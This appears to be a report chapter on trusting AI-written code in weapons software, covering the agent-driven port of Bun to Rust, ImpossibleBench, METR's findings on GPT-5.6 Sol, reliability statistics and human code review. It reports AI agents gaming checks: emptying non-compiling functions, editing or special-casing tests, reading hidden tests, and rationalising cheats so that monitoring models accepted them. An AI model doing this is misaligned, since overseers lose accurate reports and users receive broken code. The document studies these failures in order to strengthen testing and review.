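The best-documented large translation of code by AI is the port of Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, described the project in July 2026 (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and it had crashes and memory leaks. Sumner had coding agents translate it into Rust in 11 days in May. He supervised them alone, with as many as 64 running at once. He put the cost at about $165,000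 and estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year.

Sumner has an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. But others have confirmed parts of his account. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which showed that the new version was already in wide use. Prisma (2026), which runs its customers' programs on Bun, tested the port against the memory leaks and connection failures it had met in the old version, and the port handled them all.

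The agents translated each of the program's 1,448 files separately and stayed as close as possible to the original, which kept the two versions easy to compare. They followed a written guide that matched patterns in Zig with patterns in Rust. Sumner tried the procedure on three files before starting on all of them.

For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation and at least two others looked for faults. Sumner gave these reviewers the changed lines without the writer's reasoning, and told them to assume the code was wrong. In one case the code had compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed that the new program would release a piece of memory while another component was still using it, and then release it a second time.

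The Rust compiler also checked the code and at one stage reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through as a list. Some agents tried to shorten the list by emptying the functions that did not compile, until Sumner changed their instructions.

The last check was Bun's own tests. They were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could run unchanged on either version. On Linux there were 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port only when it passed the tests on every platform, and he confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any. He also read a lot of the new code beside the old. But the change added just over a million lines, far more than one engineer could read closely in 11 days.

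By 8 July the team knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version and failed in the new one. The reviewing agents and the tests had missed all of them. Sumner wrote that most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One bug involved a line that both did some work and checked the result. The Zig version always ran the whole line. The agents translated it with a Rust macro called `debug_assert!`, which the compiler leaves out of release builds along with everything inside it. The work was therefore done in the debug build, which developers use to find faults, but not in the release build that users receive. For a missile, the equivalent would be to test one build of the autopilot and load another.

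Another regression came from a temporary number. The agents set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of the original 2,048, with a comment that a later stage would supply the real value, but the number and the comment both stayed. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects needed more. Small test projects would never have reached the limit.

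Nineteen regressions in 535,496 lines is about one per 28,000 lines. The new version also fixed 128 old faults, by Sumner's count. In one test, after 2,000 repetitions of a task, the old version used 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one used 609.

The number of faults introduced has probably grown since. The Bun team released the Rust version to all users on 20 August. The release notes for the first update two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), list at least 13 more regressions. One made network requests time out too early if their time limit was four seconds or less. The notes do not attribute the regressions to the translation, and other changes may have been responsible. The August release also added many new features and altered Bun's behaviour to match a competing tool more closely (*Bun 1.4*, 2026).

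Bun had advantages that a weapons programme would lack. It already had a very large set of tests, and its users found more faults by running it on their own projects. When Bun fails, a programmer usually loses some time and can return to the previous version. A missile's users may fire it only a few times a year, and they cannot repeat a failed interception with the old software.

### Comparing the old program with the new

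The old version of Bun passed its tests, so a test that the new version failed pointed to a difference between the two. Comparison testing checks for differences directly, by feeding the same inputs to both programs and looking for any difference in the outputs.

For a missile autopilot, engineers could take sensor readings recorded in flight, run them through the old and new versions, and compare the fin commands at every step. They could then do the same with millions of artificial readings, including extreme ones. They don't need to work out the correct output for each input, because the old program supplies it. This makes comparison testing attractive for old software, which often has no complete specification.

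Two correct versions may still produce slightly different outputs, because compilers can order the arithmetic differently, which changes the rounding. Testers therefore have to set a tolerance loose enough to ignore these harmless differences but tight enough to catch a small error that grows over a long run. They also need to compare how long each version takes on the real flight computer. They should let each version fly its own simulated missile, because a slight difference in one command changes the next readings.

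A comparison test checks whether the new program matches the old one, which is a problem when the old one is wrong. Bun's Zig code could write one place past the end of a list, and the agents copied this error into the Rust version. It did more visible harm there. The new version's smaller storage blocks made the faulty line easier to reach, and Rust stopped the program where the Zig version on Mac and Linux would have written to the wrong memory. If the agents had corrected the error, a comparison test that reached it would have reported a difference, and someone would have had to decide which version was right.

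Unstated assumptions survive in the same way. If engineers had translated Ariane 4's guidance software perfectly and compared the two versions using recordings from Ariane 4 flights, the outputs would have matched. They would also have matched on the planned flight path of Ariane 5, because both versions would have shut down at the same moment. The testers would have found the fault only if they had looked at the outputs themselves, or had also tested against a requirement such as "the unit must supply valid data until the end of the flight".

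An old C program may also not have one fixed behaviour. If its result for 40,000.0 depends on the compiler, the testers have no reliable answer to compare with. They have to find out whether such a value can occur and then decide what the program should do.

### TRACTOR and the case for rewriting

The largest American effort to automate such translations is TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), which DARPA, the research agency of the Department of Defense, announced in 2024. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* sets the goal of matching the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer by combining language models with program analysis tools. MIT Lincoln Laboratory runs the evaluation and publishes the test problems. DARPA's description gives no success rate, so TRACTOR does not yet show how accurately AI can translate C programs, let alone control software.

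The teams doing this work have mostly described their aims and methods. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that four universities received $5 million to build tools that convert C safely and verifiably, and lists aircraft control software among the uses of C. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes work at the chip maker Intel on testing large numbers of translations for equivalence. It claims that memory errors cause up to 70 per cent of serious security flaws in real software. That figure is for software in general, and no firm appears to have published results for translated weapons code.

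Memory errors are the main argument for leaving C. If a C program stores eleven readings in a space reserved for ten, the eleventh can overwrite whatever lies next to it, perhaps a number that sets how sharply the autopilot turns. An attacker who can cause such an error on purpose may be able to take over the machine. Rust's compiler rejects many of these errors before the program runs, and the program stops if one of the rest occurs while it is running. The exception is code that the programmer has marked "unsafe", which made up about 4 per cent of the new code in Bun. The US National Security Agency has advised organisations to abandon C and C++, according to ITPro's *DARPA wants to accelerate translation of C code to Rust*. DARPA (2024) argued that the Department of Defense's long-lived systems depend on languages like C more than most systems do.

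The benefit for control software is harder to estimate. The statistics cover security flaws, many of them in browsers and operating systems, which constantly request and release memory. Rules for safety-critical code often forbid this once the program has started, so some of the most common errors should be rarer there. Memory errors also caused neither the Patriot failure nor the loss of Ariane 5. Ada already had checks of the kind that Rust offers, and on Ariane 5 the check detected the error, but the unit then shut down and the rocket was lost. Stopping is usually better than continuing with corrupted memory for a tool like Bun, but it can be fatal for an autopilot in flight. The Ariane board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data, and engineers who translate control software into Rust would need to decide, for each possible error, how the machine keeps flying.

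Maintenance may be a stronger reason to rewrite. Some weapons stay in service for decades, and the people who understand their software retire. The Patriot's program was already about 20 years old in 1991, and few programmers now learn assembly language. Every correction is slow and risky because nobody can be sure what else depends on the code. The processors that run these programs also go out of production, which forces the owner to move the software whether or not anyone understands it. Sumner thought he would never have attempted a rewrite without the agents, and would have kept fixing the same kinds of fault one at a time.

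However, a line-by-line translation carries over only the code. If agents had translated Ariane 4's software, they would have found four protected conversions and three unprotected ones, with no explanation of the difference. Copying these unchanged would have preserved the fault, while protecting all seven would have removed it but might have pushed the computer over its workload limit, which was not in the code either.

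The Ariane board recommended that reviewers identify every assumption in the flight software about the size of the numbers it receives, and give the documents that justify those assumptions the same attention as the code. Coding agents could do much of this search by listing every conversion in a large program, working out the highest value each can accept and marking the unprotected ones. For Ariane 5, the list would have included the conversion of the horizontal bias, with a limit of 32,767. An engineer with the new rocket's flight path could then have calculated that the horizontal bias would exceed that limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

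## Passing the tests: experiments with AI coding agents

Jarred Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests to decide when the agents had finished translating Bun. Any programme that lets agents rewrite more code than people can read will probably do the same. But passing a test is weaker evidence if the agent that wrote the code could see or edit the test, or learned to program by passing similar tests.

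Suppose a test gives a guidance routine a closing speed of 1,500 metres per second and a rotation of 0.01 radians per second, and passes if the routine returns a commanded acceleration of 60. A programmer can pass the test by writing the guidance law, or by writing a line that returns 60 for exactly those two inputs, which leaves the routine useless for any others. A programmer who has not seen the test has little choice but to write the guidance law. One who can edit the test file can also change the expected value to match whatever the routine returns.

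Developers train coding models partly by giving them tasks with tests and reinforcing the attempts that pass. This makes the models better at programming, but it also reinforces any shortcut that the tests don't catch.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

How often agents take shortcuts is hard to measure, because most programs that pass their tests probably do so legitimately. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using a language model to alter the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. In one version, the model changed a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. In the other, it added a test that expected a different answer for the same input as an existing test. The agents were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that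 followed these instructions would always fail the tests, so every pass meant that the agent had cheated.

The tasks were 103 hard puzzles, each needing one function, and 349 repairs to real Python projects with many files. For the repairs, the researchers also ran the original human fix against the altered tests and dropped any task where the fix still passed.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the repairs with one changed answer and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9 per cent of the puzzles with one changed answer. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap between repairs and puzzles, because the agents cheated more on the easier repairs.

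Some agents edited the tests, which a reviewer could spot in the list of changed files. Other methods were harder to catch. GPT-5 once created an error code that counted as equal to any text it was compared with, so two contradictory tests both passed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted how many times the test had called it and gave a different answer the second time. On the repairs with contradictory tests, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used a wider mix of methods.

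Zhong and colleagues then tried two simple safeguards. They compared the strict wording described above with looser instructions, and they gave the agent a command to stop work and call for a human.

| Safeguard | Tasks with contradictory tests | Model | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | Puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions | Puzzles | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
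| Strict instructions | Repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions | Repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Command to call for a human | Repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Command to call for a human | Repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The command had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Strict wording nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the puzzles but had little effect on its cheating on the repairs, which are closer to maintaining a weapon's software.

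The researchers also had two Claude models read the agents' transcripts and look for cheating. The models caught 86 to 89 per cent of it on the puzzles but only 42 to 65 per cent on the repairs. In one repair, the agent was supposed to stop a program from preferring the old names of two settings. The altered test expected the old name, so the agent kept that preference and called it backward compatibility. The monitoring model accepted this explanation, and a busy human reviewer might have too.

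These rates do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. They also come from 2025 models working in Python, which few programmers would use for an autopilot. How much the rates matter for control software depends largely on how often real tests contradict what the code is supposed to do.

### How often the tests are wrong

The repairs in ImpossibleBench came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI published in 2024 after three experts had checked each one. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4 per cent of the problems. Some tests required details that the description did not mention,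 such as the name of a new function. Others checked for three repairs when the description included only one.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems and found flaws in 82 of them, or 59 per cent. It chose those 138 because a model kept failing them, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. The 82 flawed problems make up 16 per cent of the 500, but there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit.

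Most of these tests rejected correct code, which puts an agent in much the same position as ImpossibleBench did, where the correct program fails and a different one passes. If an agent tunes an autopilot to satisfy a faulty test, the result may be worse than its first attempt. These errors may therefore lead to bad code, even though they seem safer than errors that let bad code through.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken. This time it also reported a more dangerous kind of error, in which the tests checked too little and an incomplete repair could pass. For 9.4 per cent of the tasks, this fault, labelled "low coverage", was the one human reviewers chose most often. OpenAI's AI-assisted review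 put the figure at 4.1 per cent.

Some agents also passed by finding an existing fix. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) reports that the coding-tool company Cursor examined Claude Opus 4.8's successful repairs on SWE-Bench Pro and found that 63 per cent used a fix taken from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. OpenAI had found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could recite some SWE-bench Verified fixes from memory. Copying a good fix does no harm in itself, but secret missile code should not be on the web or in a model's training data, so scores on public projects may overstate how well an agent would repair guidance software.

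### Hidden tests and GPT-5.6 Sol

Hiding the tests from the agents in ImpossibleBench cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored their performance on those tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, but did not stop the other kinds of cheating.

Hiding files from an agent only works if the agent cannot reach them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

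METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The result depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
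|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding those attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI reviewed the post, but METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.

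A programme that counted passes without checking for cheating would have recorded the highest figure. For a weapon, what the model could have done without cheating also matters less, because the code that goes into the missile is the code the model wrote by cheating.

### What a long run of passes shows

Even fair tests can miss faults. If a program fails on a fraction p of its uses, and testers draw n cases at random from the conditions it will run in, the probability that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ.

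To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the program fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need enough cases that a program with exactly that failure rate would pass them all only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,955.8

They therefore need 29,956 tests without a failure. A quick approximation is to divide three by the target failure rate.

A failure rate of one in 10,000 is a modest target by the standards of safety engineering. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that British guidelines for nuclear power never assumed safety software would fail less often than this. Yet flight tests cannot come close to demonstrating it. If a missile flies 20 times without a software failure, its software could still fail on nearly 14 per cent of flights, at 95 per cent confidence.

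The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample and that the code was not written to fit them. If an agent has written a special case for every test, the program will pass all 29,956 whatever its real failure rate. Most test suites are also not random samples, because programmers choose cases they think might fail. That is a sensible way to find faults, but the failure rate then can't be calculated from the number of passes.

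For machines that run continuously, engineers set targets per hour. A common target for an airliner's critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same formula, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years on one machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) works through a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A single unit that just met that target would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 units on test, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

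Computing has become much cheaper since then. A million simulated copies running at normal speed would complete three billion hours in about four months. Butler and Finelli doubted that testers could speed up the process much, partly because flight computers already run near their capacity and someone has to check whether each answer is right. A modern data centre weakens the first objection. But these runs would only show how the software behaves in the simulator, with the failures and weather that its designers included. Nobody can be sure enough of the simulator's accuracy to conclude that the software would fail as rarely as once in a billion hours of real use.

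Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Observers who start with no particular belief about a program and see it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For the same chance of it lasting a billion hours, they would need either a billion hours of testing without failure or other strong evidence, such as a mathematical proof.

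### What a change does to the record

These figures apply to one version of the software. After an edit, the testers have a different program that has passed no tests. Most edits do little harm, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make the software. The Patriot's partial clock correction turned an error of 2 millimetres into one of hundreds of metres.

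They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing such a fault gains almost nothing, and the edit might introduce a new one that causes an error every week. In some old systems, fixes eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

Frequent edits leave each version of the software with a short operating record. Suppose an army runs 100 radar computers around the clock. In a year without changes or failures, they accumulate 876,000 hours, enough to claim less than one failure in about 292,000 hours. If agents help the programmers release a new version every week, no version runs for more than 16,800 hours in total, and the claim weakens to less than one failure in about 5,600 hours, no matter how many years the weekly releases continue.

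The software may still be getting better. Weekly releases could remove faults that a yearly schedule would leave in place for months, and a faster fix would have helped the crews at Dhahran. But the army can no longer show from the operating record that the latest version is better.

It could instead run a full set of 29,956 tests on every release, if they run quickly enough. The testers would have to draw new cases each time, because if an agent sees which cases failed and edits the code until they pass, the old cases are no longer an independent sample.

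Allowing repeated attempts makes a faulty program more likely to pass, even when the test cases are new. A program that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 5 per cent chance of passing the whole test set. If an agent submits ten different programs with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 40 per cent. Across all the models in ImpossibleBench, allowing up to ten submissions raised the rate of cheating on repairs with contradictory tests from 33 to 38 per cent.

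Testers should therefore record failures as well as passes. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, after a fault is fixed, it is more conservative to keep the earlier results, including the failure, and assume the fix changed nothing than to restart the count from zero. For example, if the software fails on the 1,000th test, restarting would require 29,956 more passes, while counting the failure would require about 46,400 more.

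### When old evidence carries over

Engineers rarely treat an edited program as completely unknown, with good reason. If someone corrects a spelling mistake in a maintenance menu, the autopilot's thousands of flight hours are still some evidence of how the edited version will behave. Mechanical engineers have long built trust this way, by changing a few parts of a proven design at a time and leaving each version in service long enough to build its own record.

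The argument depends on two claims, that the old version was good enough and that the change did not make it worse. Doubts about the two add up, so if engineers have 1 per cent doubt about the old version and 10 per cent about the change, the argument supports 89 per cent confidence in the new version. Even a perfect record for the old version would support only 90 per cent. Engineers can raise that limit with further tests, but not with more operating hours on the old version.

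The risk of an unnoticed fault also grows with each edit. If each edit has a 1 per cent chance of introducing one, 50 edits have about a 40 per cent chance of introducing at least one. A yearly release that bundles the same 50 edits has the same problem, but the team can run one long test on it.

Littlewood and Strigini accept the old evidence only if the interactions between the parts, and each part's effect on the whole, are simple and well understood. They suggest running separate functions on separate hardware, or at least having the computer stop one function from writing to another's memory. Engineers who edit control software should also show that the edit does not delay anything, add to the processor's workload or change the range of the numbers the code passes on.

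The averaging filter would fail the check on delay. The Patriot correction was small but not isolated. Ariane 5's software would have passed all these checks, so engineers also have to show that the conditions of use have not changed.

Statisticians have tried to quantify such arguments. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a method for using an older system's record to assess its replacement in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. In methods of this kind, the assessor states only what he or she can justify, such as a level of confidence that the new version is no worse. The calculation then considers every set of beliefs consistent with that statement and gives the most pessimistic result. This guards against overoptimistic estimates, but someone still has to analyze the change to justify the stated confidence.

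The old record must also be detailed enough to distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a self-driving car that decides whether to step in. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only the total of four failures would not show how many were missed dangers. They found that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even if the assessor tries to use it cautiously. An air-defence battery can fail in the same two ways, by firing at a friendly aircraft or missing a missile.

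### Better tests and their limits

Another remedy is to have someone other than the code's author write the tests. This prevents an agent from writing an easy test for its own code, but the tester and the programmer can still make the same mistake. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed on average 7 times in 10,000, but they failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder, so people working separately tend to get them wrong together. Two AI models that learned from similar code might share even more of their errors, so using a second model as the tester would add less protection than it appears to.

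Randomly generated inputs are hard to cheat on, because the agent cannot write a special case for a value that nobody has chosen yet. They also suit the formula that gave 29,956 tests, provided that the generator imitates real use. A generator based on Ariane 4's flights would have missed the fault that destroyed Ariane 5. Random tests are poor at finding a fault that occurs at only one value. If a sensor reading has 32 bits, a generator that picks every reading with equal probability will produce any particular one about once in 4.3 billion tries. Testers also need something to check each output against, such as the old program, a separate model of the missile, or a requirement that holds for every input.

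Some checks don't run the program. The software Umer used to check chatbot code against MISRA C++ searches the source code for forbidden constructions, so the choice of test cases doesn't matter. It found ten places where the code silently converted a number to a smaller format, the same kind of operation that failed on Ariane 5. But this check is no substitute for tests. Of the five programs, the one with the fewest violations was the one that didn't compile. An agent could also satisfy the rule against silent conversions without removing the danger, because writing the conversion out explicitly ends the warning, but a number that is too large still won't fit.

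A simulation that includes the real flight computer is harder to pass by a trick, because the missile has to fly to the target and the processor has to meet its deadlines. But an optimiser can still exploit errors in the simulator. Zhong and colleagues recall a 1998 report of a program that evolved ways to land an aircraft. The program used a force so large that it overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and became zero, which earned a perfect score. An agent should therefore have no access to the simulator's code, and engineers should look at the simulated flights as well as the scores.

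These simulations run no faster than real time, but this may not matter much for a short flight. If each flight lasts a minute, one test bench can complete 29,956 of them in about three weeks, not counting reset time, and ten benches would need about two days. A missile programme could therefore test every monthly release, including those that contain AI-written code, to a standard of one failure in 10,000 simulated launches.

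Faults that build up over a long run, like the Patriot's, are much harder to test for this way. Running 29,956 tests of 100 hours each on one test bench would take 342 years, unless the testers knew to set the clock ahead.

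## Human review at a company that doubled its code output with AI

Human review is a safeguard for AI-written code because reviewers can notice faults that no test covers, such as a clock error that matters only after 20 hours or a filter that delays the autopilot. But coding agents can write code much faster than people can read it, so reviewers either fall behind or read less.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one company's records to show what happened to code review as output grew. The company, which the paper does not name, sells customer-support software, so faults in its code are far less dangerous than faults in a missile's. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The study followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted pull requests, which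 are sets of edits that a programmer submits for review before merging them into the official version.

The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-written. He and colleagues attributed only part of this growth to AI. They compared developers with their co-workers in the same months and estimated that AI increased pull requests by a factor of about 1.46, but they consider that figure uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

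The gain also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, but by 12 per cent in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. A weapons programme with decades-old software might therefore gain less speed and put less strain on its reviewers.

### How review changed

The company's number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while its number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share reviewed by at least one human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

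The percentages show only part of the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, there were about 310 at the end, which divide roughly as follows.

| Human review | Before, out of 100 | After, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number he or she approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but the changes were also getting longer, from a median of 35 lines to 61. All of these silent approvals would satisfy a rule that requires only a human's approval.

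AI-written pull requests also spent about 20 per cent more time between the first human review and the merge than other changes of similar size by the same author, and received about 9 per cent more comments. The extra time includes waiting, so it doesn't show that people read the code more carefully.

Before output increased, the slowest tenth of changes that received a written comment took at least 63 hours from first edit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all changes, the delay peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more of them bypassed this kind of review.

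### What a flat revert rate measures

Despite the thinner review, the usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes more often. Within a week of merging one, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general.

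The researchers concluded that quality had not suddenly dropped. This is plausible for software that customers use every day, because many faults would show up quickly. But the researchers warned that counting reverts and follow-up fixes misses some defects and gives little information about how easy the code will be to maintain.

A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a change and decides to undo the change instead of correcting it. The Bun team kept its Rust port despite 19 known regressions, so the port would count as a success if judged by reverts. The Patriot's partial clock correction, if Skeel was right about it, would also have counted as a success until someone recorded how far the range gate had shifted. Crews have few chances to notice faults in a missile they rarely fire.

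The number of faults can also grow while the rate stays flat. At the company, reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4 as output grew. The number that matters for a missile is the count of dangerous faults in the software version it carries.

### How long the reading takes

At an assumed 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 2,700 hours to read the 535,496 lines of Bun's old code. The right rate depends on the code and on what the reviewer is looking for. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers up to 10 minutes for files that averaged 77 lines, which is about 460 lines an hour if they used all the time. Those files were short and self-contained. Someone who has to work out how each line affects an autopilot would probably read much more slowly.

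The table shows results for different rates, assuming that a reviewer can concentrate on reading code for four hours a day and that the reading has to keep pace with the agents, which translated Bun in 11 days.

| Lines per hour | Hours to read 535,496 lines | Reviewers needed to finish in 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,355 | 122 |
| 200 | 2,677 | 61 |
| 400 | 1,339 | 31 |
| 460 | 1,164 | 27 |

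Even at the fastest rate, reading the old code alone would have taken 27 people, and the new code was nearly twice as long.

The average developer at the company that He and colleagues studied changed 5,246 lines a month before the mandate and 12,505 in April 2026. At 200 lines an hour, a colleague would have needed 26 hours a month to read that output before the mandate and 63 hours afterwards, which is over a third of a 160-hour month. Some of those lines were deletions or machine-generated files, which need less attention.

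### What reviewers find

Reviewers can read every line and still miss faults. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily better at it.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether instructions help reviewers find security flaws. They gave 150 people, most of them working software engineers, 160 lines of Java with two such flaws. The code wrote users' passwords and email addresses to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. The researchers told some participants to look for security problems and gave others no special instructions.

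Without the instruction, 3 per cent found the first flaw and 21 per cent found the second. With it, 46 per cent found the first and 61 per cent found the second. The eightfold increase that Braz and colleagues describe is in the odds, meaning the chance of finding a flaw divided by the chance of missing it. The detection rate rose about fifteenfold for the first flaw and threefold for the second.

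Many of those who missed the flaws had been checking something else, such as structure or readability. Some lacked the necessary knowledge, and a few thought security was someone else's job.

Even after the instruction, about half the reviewers missed the first flaw. If each reviewer has a 46 per cent chance of finding a fault and they miss faults independently, there is an 84 per cent chance that at least one of three reviewers will find it. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to miss the same difficult faults.

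Both experiments predate today's coding agents and used security flaws in web software, so their percentages don't carry over directly to missile code. But they show that competent people can read a short program and miss a serious fault, and that what they are told to look for greatly affects what they find.

### Automation bias

Reviewers of AI-written code may also trust it too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on a machine's output and discounting evidence against it. People with this bias may follow a machine's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

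Khojah and colleagues ran an experiment to isolate the effect of believing that an AI wrote the code. They recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files with deliberately inserted faults. Labels attributed some sections to a fictional AI tool, although people had written all the code. The researchers rotated the labels, so the same section was labelled as AI-written for some reviewers but not for others. An eye tracker recorded how long reviewers looked at each part and how far their eyes jumped, since short jumps suggest close reading.

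The reviewers looked at the labelled sections for longer, by up to 60 per cent for more complex code, and the length of their eye movements hardly changed. They would probably have skimmed those sections if they had simply deferred to the AI. The researchers did not measure how many faults the reviewers found, so the extra attention may not have helped. People may also be more careful in a one-hour session with an eye tracker than with a queue of changes at work.

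A much larger experiment also found no sign that an AI label makes reviewers more lenient. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Disclosing that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to the engineers' ratings or the number of comments they left. Nearly all the engineers used AI to write code themselves, and the researchers could not tell how many had noticed the label. Some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, until the researchers required at least one.

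People appear to be less careful when they are trying to finish a task than when someone has asked them to review code. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues gave some professional developers an AI tool rigged to suggest insecure code. Depending on the task, 70 to 100 per cent of the programs written with it were vulnerable. Developers without a tool were less likely to write insecure code. A programmer who has asked an agent for a change and wants to move on may behave more like the developers who used the rigged tool than like the reviewers in the eye-tracking experiment.

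Reviewers' habits may also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' changes to open-source projects. The reviewers approved 30.1 per cent of these changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 per cent in the second. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Over roughly the same period, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

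Yu and colleagues think reviewers most likely approved more of the agents' code out of habit, but the agents may have improved, which would make the additional approvals reasonable. Researchers would need to know how many faults the code contained to distinguish between these explanations. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias and fatigue among the effects on reviewers that still need controlled studies.

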